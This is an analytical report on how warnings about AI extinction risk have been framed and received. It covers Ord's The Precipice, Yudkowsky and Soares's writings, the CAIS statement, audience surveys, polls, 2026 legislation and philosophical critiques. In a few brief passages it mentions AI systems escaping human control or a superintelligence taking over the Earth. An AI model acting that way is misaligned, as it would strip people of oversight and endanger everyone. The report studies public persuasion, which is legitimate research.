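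In both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, writing about the risk made it feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites. But support for policies rose by only 0.16 in the first experiment and by 0.54 in the second. If the researchers had measured only how close the risks felt, the two experiments would have seemed equally successful.

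Researchers testing Ord's story should likewise ask readers separately how likely a catastrophe is, how likely a good future is, and how bad extinction would be. They should also ask whether readers think the remedies would work, people can act together, and they themselves can contribute. They should measure fear, hope and dread, and ask readers to rank extinction against other issues, as Coleman and colleagues did. The policy questions should cover a regulator and a pause. They should also cover faster AI development, because reading about a good future might make people impatient for it.

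Some outcomes should require participants to give up time or money. Social Change Lab measured people's willingness to act on different AI harms in a trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Researchers could also count how many people write to their representative, give away part of their payment or return a week later for a longer reading. They should repeat the main questions after one month and six months, and include in the analysis everyone assigned to a text, even those who stopped reading.

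Even the full story would be only a few pages long, whereas people spend days or weeks reading a book. A second trial could offer volunteers either *The Precipice* or an equally long book on another subject and compare the two groups, including people who did not finish. People who volunteer to read a 480-page book about extinction are not typical of the public, but they may resemble the people Ord hopes will choose careers in the field. Researchers would need to follow them for years to learn whether they chose such careers.

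## Public campaigns: what was said and what followed

Campaigns can run for years and reach people who would never sign up for an experiment. But campaigners can't choose their audience at random or control what else is in the news, so the most useful questions about each campaign are fairly basic: how the writers described the danger, how much they said about a good future, what they wanted people to do, whom they reached, and whether anyone measured the result.

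### The Precipice and its reviewers

Ord paired a one-in-six existential risk with the prospect of a very long and happy future. He asked fairly modest things of readers, such as talking about extinction in public. Reviewers mostly noticed the mixture of danger and hope. In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) wrote in The Spectator that Ord's was "not a gloomy book" and found the last section moving. The book's website quotes his remark that Ord's hope for the future is infectious, but omits the end of the sentence, where Chivers adds that Ord's "horrified wonder at how close we have come to destroying it" is infectious too.

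The website also quotes The New Yorker's reviewer, who thought readers might find the case for saving humanity "even more arresting than the array of potential cataclysms". Both quotes were chosen for publicity, so they are weak evidence of how the typical reader reacted.

In February 2021 a reviewer for The New York Review of Books praised Ord's "light touch" with cosmic questions and his harrowing stories of nuclear near-misses and escaped germs. But the reviewer found his case for caring "very moralizing", because it depends on happiness and achievements that may lie millions of years away. The reviewer preferred a more selfish argument, borrowed from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that much of what people do now, from looking for a cure for cancer to making art, would lose its point if humanity were about to end. This argument gives readers something to lose in their own lifetimes.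 That may matter because, in the pooled experiments, messages that stressed only the severity of a harm did not clearly change behaviour.

The two reviewers disagreed about Ord's advice. Chivers found it "woolly" at times and couldn't see how hundreds of countries would turn prudence and caution into action. The New York Review of Books reviewer thought the practical proposals were "eminently reasonable". Both could be right, because a proposal can be sensible even if no one knows how to get it adopted.

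*In Optimism Lies Urgency* (Hazel, 2020) predicts that readers will resist Ord's use of "we" more than anything else. Hazel imagines a reader called Ann, who cares about inequality and distrusts anyone who claims to speak for all of humanity. Ord's arguments don't persuade Ann, but his descriptions of the deep future give her, to her surprise, "a moment of cosmic optimism". Because Ann is invented, her response shows how Hazel thought the book worked, but not how many real sceptics it persuaded. Researchers could test whether "we" puts readers off by giving some readers a version in which "we" must act and others a version that names governments and companies.

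The pandemic makes the book's reception even harder to interpret. Hazel couldn't tell whether the pandemic would "damn or consecrate" the book. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) presented Ord's estimate alongside the world's failure to prepare for COVID-19. Readers who found the book convincing that spring had just watched a virus shut down whole countries. 80,000 Hours also mails free copies to people who join its newsletter, so some readers were already interested before they started.

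Eighteen months after publication, Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, used part of Ord's story in a speech to the United Nations (Johnson, 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). He told the delegates that humanity was "now sweet 16" and quoted Ord's line about being just old enough to get into serious trouble. Johnson was talking about climate change, which Ord considers a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe this century. He warned that grandchildren would know who the culprits were, and then called humanity "awesome in our power to save ourselves". He also listed actions with deadlines, such as ending the use of coal power by 2030 in rich countries and by 2040 in developing countries.

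Johnson kept Ord's metaphor but applied it to a different danger and proposed a more specific remedy. The speech is good evidence that comparing humanity to an adolescent is memorable, but not that the comparison changes policy, because governments had been preparing for the Glasgow climate summit long before he spoke.

### Two warnings in 2023

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI. On 29 March 2023 he published an article in TIME. An open letter published the same day called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Yudkowsky hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

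He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The best outcome he described was survival. He quoted an email from his partner about a little girl, Nina, who had lost a tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking she wouldn't get the chance to grow up.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track every sale of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. These are jobs for governments, which ordinary readers could only hope to influence. Two days later he added that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the policy: "I expect that we all die." In Witte's terms, he described an enormous threat and a remedy he thought might work, then told readers that the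 world probably wouldn't use it.

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* got a lot of attention. One commenter on a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was appalled that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes. Yudkowsky spent much of his follow-up explaining that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. The airstrikes were a small part of the article, but they took up much of the discussion he had hoped to have about AI.

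Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Its Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

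The sentence includes no probability, no description of a good future and no policy proposal. That made it easier to sign, because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both agree with it. But a reader who accepts it learns nothing about what to do next. The press release is a little more encouraging. In it Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and needed to make the same effort again, but anyone who saw only the sentence missed this.

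In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. They weren't trying to win over the public with one sentence, and by their standard the list of names was itself a success. The press release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll came before the statement, so it can't show the statement's effect.

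### A bestseller with a drastic remedy

In 2022 Yudkowsky described MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". Lawfare reports that his pessimism has hardly changed since, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025, leaves more room for action. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, but that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built one yet and people can still prevent it. The publisher's description on Apple Books also says that it is not too late to change course.

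On its own, "Everyone dies" would be like the invented doom message that Rogers's formula scored at zero. The first half of the title, "If anyone builds it", supplies a way out, because the near-certainty applies only after someone builds the machine and whether anyone will is left open. By this report's definitions, the title is doom-centred but still counts as a fear appeal. It offers less than Ord's narrative does, though. Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, sums up the underlying story as "Our only hope is not to try."

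MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) gave readers something small to do, offering discussion questions and support for reading groups, possibly including free copies. Most people could start a reading group, whether or not they think it would help stop an AI company.

According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and electronic non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers. One reader asked what this meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. A place on the list depends on what else is selling that week and doesn't show how many buyers finished the book or believed it. The New Yorker and The Guardian later named it one of the best books of the year. Its frightening title evidently didn't stop it from selling well, but nobody knows how it would have sold with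 a more hopeful one.

The critics divided roughly as follows:

| Reviewer | On the danger | On the rest of the book |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) | Yudkowsky has been wrong before, but a serial doom-monger can still be right | Readers should beware of their own motivated reasoning |
| Transformer's *Book Review* | Should be a wake-up call | A chore to read |
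| *I enjoyed most of IABIED* | The best introduction for a general audience, though not fully persuasive | The last part is bad and readers should probably skip it |
| The Spectator's *The end is nigh* | Unconvincing | The remedy could start a nuclear war |

Two of the four objected to what the book recommends, including one who liked most of it. Chivers had complained that Ord's recommendations were too vague. Campaigners probably have to put up with one complaint or the other. A specific remedy gives critics something to attack, but it also lets readers judge whether it would work. In the pooled experiments, believing that the remedy works seemed to strengthen fear appeals.

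MIRI hasn't offered much evidence of the book's effect on readers. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking only for himself, replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk".

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the only measurement of a live audience, a survey of people at a talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares therefore helped run a survey that measured his own persuasiveness.

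About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the questions both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe by choosing one of seven ranges. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because the ranges are wide and the median respondent moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

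People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. The striking result for experts reflects just two people who changed their minds, and the experts were self-described. The other rows fit the idea that a first warning moves people more than a tenth, as the experiment with the invented drug also suggested.

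The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title, so they were not typical members of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share of the first survey's respondents who raised their estimates would be 22% rather than 33%.

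The survey was anonymous, but respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree after hearing someone argue for an hour that AI is deadly. There was no follow-up survey a month later.

In their main question, Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone could put the risk at 90% on that assumption and still think humanity will be fine, because they expect governments to step in. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether a ban would work, whether people felt hopeful, or what they planned to do. The survey measured only the first of Witte's two appraisals, how threatening the audience thought unrestrained AI was.

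It also cannot separate the effect of the gloom from the effect of the arguments, because Soares gave reasons for his grim conclusion and Kestin made him defend them. An equally long evening with a more hopeful speaker might have had a larger or smaller effect.

### Hope and fear in separate essays, and in one film

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written a hopeful essay about AI and a worried one. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined powerful AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought it could also reduce poverty and mental illness. He wrote that fear can motivate people but isn't enough, and that they also need hope. He asked little of his readers beyond taking that future seriously.

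*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about what could go wrong, including biological weapons, new forms of tyranny and AI systems that escape human control. Amodei wanted better methods of training and inspecting AI, laws that make companies more open about the risks, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. He thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively.

Amodei's essay begins with a scene from *Contact*, a film based on a novel by Carl Sagan. An astronomer is asked what she would say to an alien civilisation, and answers that she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei's image of adolescent technology resembles Ord's comparison of humanity to a 16-year-old, but this doesn't show that Amodei got the idea from *The Precipice*, because both writers admire Sagan, who used it first. Shared sources would make it similarly hard to trace the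 influence of most of the best images in a hopeful story.

Someone who reads only one of the essays gets a much less balanced picture than a reader of Ord's book. In the experiment from May 2024, good news about AI made people more eager to develop it, so the hopeful essay may also have effects that Amodei's critics dislike. Amodei's company would profit from that development, which gives readers a reason to discount his promises.

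Many people didn't share his hopes to begin with. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people Time magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The influential people saw many potential benefits, while the public saw few and worried about losing control of AI. Most readers can therefore learn more from an essay about cures and prosperity than from another warning, but they are also more likely to doubt it.

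The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) tries to combine fear and hope, as its title suggests. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would grow up in, so he asked people who expect disaster, people who expect abundance, and the heads of AI companies. Like Nina's tooth in Yudkowsky's article, the coming baby makes an abstract danger personal. A film can do this better than a one-sentence statement, and it reaches people who wouldn't read a long essay. But viewers choose to see it, and counting them wouldn't show whether they left more frightened, more hopeful or just better informed.

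### What the polls add

Polls avoid part of this problem because pollsters can question people who never chose to hear about the subject. They bring difficulties of their own, as these results show:

| When | Who answered | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2023 | Americans | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed |
| June 2023 | 402 Americans recruited online | "I worry that AI will take over the world" | Most disagreed |
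| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | The same | About 40% agreed |
| March 2026 | 89 people before the Harvard talk | The same | 93% agreed |

The first three polls took place within about three months of each other, yet someone could cite them to argue either that most Americans feared AI or that most didn't. Much of the difference comes from the statements respondents were given. Agreeing that extinction should be a priority commits a respondent to nothing, so it is much easier than saying one personally worries about a takeover. The June survey also had some participants talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering.

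*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that survey nearly three years after participants answered it, so it is easy to mistake for a recent one.

The last three polls used the same wording as the Statement on AI Risk, and agreement ranged from about 40% to 93%. Some of that difference could be due to the passage of time, but the two Harvard samples mainly show how much agreement depends on who is in the sample. The audience at the talk had come to hear about AI and extinction, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

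YouGov has asked similar groups of Americans the same question more than once, which makes it possible to see a trend. Concern about AI ending humanity rose between 2023 and 2026 among liberals but hardly at all among conservatives. Part of the reason may be that a Republican administration had taken up the cause of rapid AI development, which would give liberals a new reason to worry and reassure conservatives. Neither improvements in AI nor the campaigns explain the difference well. Conservatives read about the same systems and use the same products, so improvements alone should have worried them too. The campaigns would have to have worked almost entirely on liberals, although Yudkowsky and Soares did not write for them in particular.

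Concern is also a long way from political priority, as the poll of voters that Jain reported showed.

### Bills and elections in 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill comes fairly close to what Yudkowsky demanded in 2023, when even a six-month pause seemed radical to many people. However, a law in one country would not stop the others.

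By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three less drastic proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None of these is law either.

A campaigner could fairly cite all this as a sign that blunt warnings work, since it came after the warnings and shared some of their ideas. But AI had become a political issue for several reasons at once. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, chatbots used by children, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Jobs and children were also the best-performing themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. Voters' anger about their bills may have made it safer for politicians to talk about superintelligence, regardless of what those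 voters thought about extinction.

The elections don't settle the question. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly, but that AI didn't seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

### Why none of this isolates tone

Each of these events has at least one good explanation other than the tone of a message:

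| What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers took *The Precipice* seriously in 2020 | A pandemic had made catastrophe easier to imagine |
| Extinction from AI became a respectable subject in 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed people, and famous scientists had spoken up |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller | AI was already in the news, and MIRI ran a launch campaign |
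| The Harvard audience raised its estimates | The arguments may have persuaded people regardless of tone, and some may have felt pressure to agree |
| Liberals became more worried between 2023 and 2026 | AI improved, and its politics became more partisan |
| Members of Congress proposed strict laws in 2026 | Voters were worried about jobs, children and electricity bills |

Timing is the hardest of these problems to resolve. GPT-4, the open letter, Yudkowsky's article and the one-sentence statement all appeared within 11 weeks in the spring of 2023, so a poll from that July can't show which of them people were reacting to. Public interest may even have led to some of the publicity, because publishers commission more books about AI, and journalists cover them more, when people are already interested.

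Campaigners also respond to one another. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after public interest surged. They found that one of the main arguments was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and they describe this as a contest in which rival frames develop together. A frightening campaign can therefore provoke hopeful replies from people who want faster progress, and an experiment that tests a single message would miss the effect of those replies on public opinion.

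Even a perfectly timed comparison would not isolate the effect of tone, because Ord and Yudkowsky differ not only in how gloomy they sound but also on the odds, the remedy and how much time is left. If one of them wins more support, readers may have found his claims more believable or his proposal more acceptable. A celebrity's name on the cover or a prime minister's in a headline could matter more than any of these differences.

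Campaigners could still learn more, at fairly low cost. When 80,000 Hours or MIRI has free books to send out, it could draw lots to decide who gets a copy now and who gets one in six months, then survey both groups just before the second batch goes out. Both groups would have asked for the book and lived through the same news, so any differences between them would show the effect of offering the book. To learn about the effect of tone, the organisation would also have to send some readers copies of the same book with a more hopeful or more frightening introduction.

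## Is the hopeful story accurate and fair?

A trial like that could show that the hopeful introduction won more support, but not that readers were right to believe it. Ord's story depends on four claims, all of which critics have attacked: that humanity can reduce existential risk and keep it low, that it can then stop to think, that the future would be very good, and that this future is in some sense everyone's.

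### Can the risk fall and stay low?

Ord's main evidence for the first claim is that new moral ideas can spread within a generation. Koehler objected that factory farming and climate change were getting worse even as more people cared about them. Her co-host Robert Wiblin was more hopeful in the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, saying that people talk about climate change because it is the environmental problem they have struggled with most, while they are fixing many others. Substitutes for meat also improve every year and might eventually make factory farming obsolete. If so, technology could solve a moral problem without people becoming much more virtuous.

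But Ord also described an obstacle that better morals might not remove. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so its citizens get about 1% of the benefit when it reduces existential risk. The government might therefore spend a hundredth of what it should, even without counting the benefit to future generations. Ord thought governments might still do enough.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on whether the risk will later fall. Suppose every century has the same value *v* and the risk per century, *r*, never changes. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one extra century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because when the risk is higher, the same proportional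 cut prevents more danger but protects a shorter expected future.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops, and call the value of the safer future that follows *S*. The same cut is now worth:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The first term can't exceed one century. The second can be enormous, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%. The figures are in centuries:

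| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Ord's hopes are at the favourable end of the range. The same cut in risk is worth about 11,600 centuries if the risk is one in six per century for three centuries and one in a million per century after that, but a tenth of a century if the risk stays at one in six forever.

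In another of Thorstad's examples, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should try hard to survive it. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. Ord's story requires the Precipice to be like the weekend, with a high risk that ends soon.

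Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom will end the danger so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become more united and more patient. Thorstad reckons that uniting the world would make existential risk at most 20 times as important to a large country as it is now, though Ord's figure for Britain implies a factor of 100. Lowering the risk from one in six to one in a million would mean dividing it by more than 160,000. However, risk need not fall in proportion to concern, since a country that cares 20 times as much might sign a treaty that removes one danger almost entirely. Patience is harder to achieve, because voters can throw out a government that is much more patient than they are.

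Thorstad finds two other routes to safety unconvincing. One is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad objects that technology, not consumption, drives the largest risks, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The other is settling space, which would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

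Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. This is a large gap in his argument, because AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's estimate and could be the quickest way to reduce the rest. Many readers would find safety under such an authority frightening, though.

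The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows which future lies ahead. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Ord made the related point to Wiblin that if several levels of future risk are possible, the safest one contributes most of the expected value. A sceptic who gives Ord's scenario only one chance in 100 should still value the cut in risk at more than 100 centuries.

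Thorstad's argument also doesn't weaken the case for protecting people alive today. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting a one-in-six risk by a tenth saves about 140 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later. That is a good reason to try to reduce the risk, even if it might not stay low. Ord's forecast that humanity "will rise to" the challenge is much less well supported.

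### Could humanity stop to think?

The economist Robin Hanson opposes Ord's second phase in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He points out that many people make similar small choices at about the same time, and that within a few decades these can add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

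Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, has similar worries. In passages that Hanson quotes, he predicts that authoritarian institutions would have to stop people from acting in their own interests, and doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asks why humanity would want to stop if it could manage 10,000 years of collective philosophy. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could make people worse at reasoning and at moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

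These objections are strongest against a long and strict pause. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped Ord start effective altruism, once suggested that the reflection might last a million years. Ord talks about centuries and doesn't ask for everything to stop. In the book, he says humanity should be confident of its broad direction before each bold step it may be unable to reverse. He hopes that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would be enough, and warns that a world government could itself lock in bad values.

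But one of Ord's examples of such a step is genetically improving human biology, which millions of parents could do one family at a time. Stopping them would require the kind of policing Hanson fears, but if they were allowed to go ahead, their private choices would settle one of the questions Ord wants humanity to think about first.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that Hanson doesn't want to steer the future towards present human values. That may explain why the idea doesn't appeal to him, but the practical objection still matters to people who do want to steer the future that way.

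AI could also upset the order of Ord's phases. He puts safety first and the big decisions later, but anyone who builds a very powerful AI with safe goals has to decide, at least roughly, what those goals should be. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with very rapid technological change soon afterwards. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), he and Guive Assadi list other decisions that could then become permanent, such as creating a world government, settling the legal rights of digital beings and dividing up resources in space. Ord told Wiblin that philosophers can discuss the ideal future in "a bit of quiet" because nobody is fighting over it yet, but they may not have long to do so if MacAskill is right about the timing.

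AI might instead let people do centuries of reflection in much less time. They would then have to judge an AI's moral advice before they had worked out what good advice would be. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that a bigger problem than lack of time is that humans are too unreliable to build or oversee powerful AI safely.

A more practical option is to postpone particular decisions. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. Temporary measures like these are easier to defend than a pause lasting centuries, but they are much less inspiring. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines viatopia as any state of society that is on track for a near-best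 future. The long reflection is one possible version.

### Surviving is not the same as flourishing

Humanity might survive, have time to think, and still waste its chance. Wiblin told Ord he thought people would probably survive and then "do something incredibly lame" with the future. Ord doesn't count a slow drift like this as an existential catastrophe, because people could still turn back at any point. Humanity could therefore avoid every existential catastrophe and still never reach Ord's third phase.

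In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) put rough numbers on this worry. He thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the average future in which it survives would be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all the risk would gain 2% of the value of the best future (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. With Ord's five-in-six chance of survival, the second gain would be 45 times the first.

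The 10% figure is much more controversial than the 80% figure. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that the value of the future may depend on many factors multiplied together, so that one serious mistake can ruin the whole product. If ten factors each turned out 80% as well as they could, the product would be only about 11% of its maximum. People could go wrong in how they treat digital minds, what they think makes a life go well, and how they share out other star systems, among other things.

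Judging by history, such mistakes are easy to miss. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't recognize them as wrong. Today tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. If they are right, Ord's evidence of progress leaves out the largest harm, because his figures on income, literacy and life expectancy cover only humans.

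But on their scale, a future is less than half as good as a near-perfect one if a coin toss between the near-perfect future and extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. They admit their view has the odd consequence that people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of near-perfection and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. A reader who would reject that gamble has little reason to accept the 10% figure. By more ordinary standards, a world without agony and injustice would already be most of the way to a very good future.

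Reducing the risk of extinction can also make the future worse for those who survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If surviving without this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would still choose the government.

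A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most changes with such lasting effects would leave humanity with less than 10% of what it could have had, and so would be existential catastrophes. Ord's definition partly supports this reply because it includes permanent dystopias. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* went further and said that an AI with the right goals would probably bring about near-optimal flourishing. But an AI that reliably served a dictator would bring about whatever the dictator wanted, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that a dictator might know what was good and not care.

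A future could also be worse than no future. MacAskill and Moorhouse's factors range from zero to one, so their product can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since humanity could easily produce futures with negative value. MacAskill does take the risk of astronomical suffering seriously. He estimates that suffering deserves roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness, but expects suffering to be less common than missed chances to do good.

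Ord once had some sympathy for this kind of doubt. According to The New York Review of Books, he "sometimes took comfort in the idea" when he was younger that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, because people who never exist can't suffer. He no longer believes this. One reply is that survivors can still decide to prevent suffering. But extinction would also end factory farms, so this reply works only if later generations are likely to treat other minds better than this one does.

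### Whose potential?

Ord writes about humanity's potential as something that everyone shares. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that researchers have tied the study of extinction to a "techno-utopian" outlook that combines transhumanism, utilitarian ethics and a strong concern for the far future. They argue that the small, unrepresentative group with these views shouldn't decide for everyone else what counts as a catastrophe. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked in this tradition, made a harsher criticism in the magazine *Aeon* the same year, arguing that "potential" largely means transforming the human species and spreading through space. If losing that potential is the worst possible outcome, a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves it intact can seem minor.

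MacAskill and Moorhouse offer some support for the idea that people don't share one vision of the future, though they were making a different point. They list moral views that imply the present world is a catastrophe. The reasons differ widely, so a future that delighted people with one of these views could horrify people with another. Many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none, opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and socialists see inequality and alienated workers.

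Ord doesn't ask people to agree on a future yet, since he leaves that choice to the long reflection. He told Wiblin that people don't have to create a "shockingly alien" world if they think it would be worse. That is a fair answer to the charge that he has already chosen humanity's future, but it is less convincing on scale. Ord describes the future in trillions of years and whole galaxies, but someone who wants a modest, contented humanity on Earth wouldn't see an empty galaxy as a loss. He also writes in his book that reaching humanity's full potential would probably turn people into something beyond today's humanity, which not everyone would welcome.

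Ord could answer much of this criticism by claiming less. Nearly everyone's hopes for humanity depend on people existing to carry them out, so people can oppose extinction together without sharing a potential in any richer sense.

It may also be unfair to ask people alive today to make sacrifices for such a future. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered a simple case in which the risk stays at one in six per century, making the future worth about six centuries. Halving the risk makes it worth 12, and removing all human-made risk makes it worth 10,000. Each reduction therefore makes the next one more valuable, so the reviewer saw no stopping point "short of bankruptcy" and thought people would become moral slaves to the future. Thorstad uses much the same arithmetic to argue that reducing the risk matters less while the risk is high, because humanity is then unlikely to survive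 for long.

Ord's practical request is reasonable and far more modest than the principle behind it, which has no obvious limit. According to the reviewer, the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing its own technological destruction as it does on ice cream, and Ord suggests raising that spending to match.

### Saying grim things plainly

Ord thinks humanity will probably survive, so he can be hopeful without hiding anything. MIRI's leaders expect disaster on the present course and believe they should say so. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it would be blunt because audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage them. Nate Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that worried people should speak up without embarrassment, because listeners take a concern less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. Connor Leahy and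 Gabriel Alfour, who run an AI company and campaign for stricter limits on the technology, were angrier. Their *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) criticised people who privately want to stop the race to build powerful AI but publicly ask for much less.

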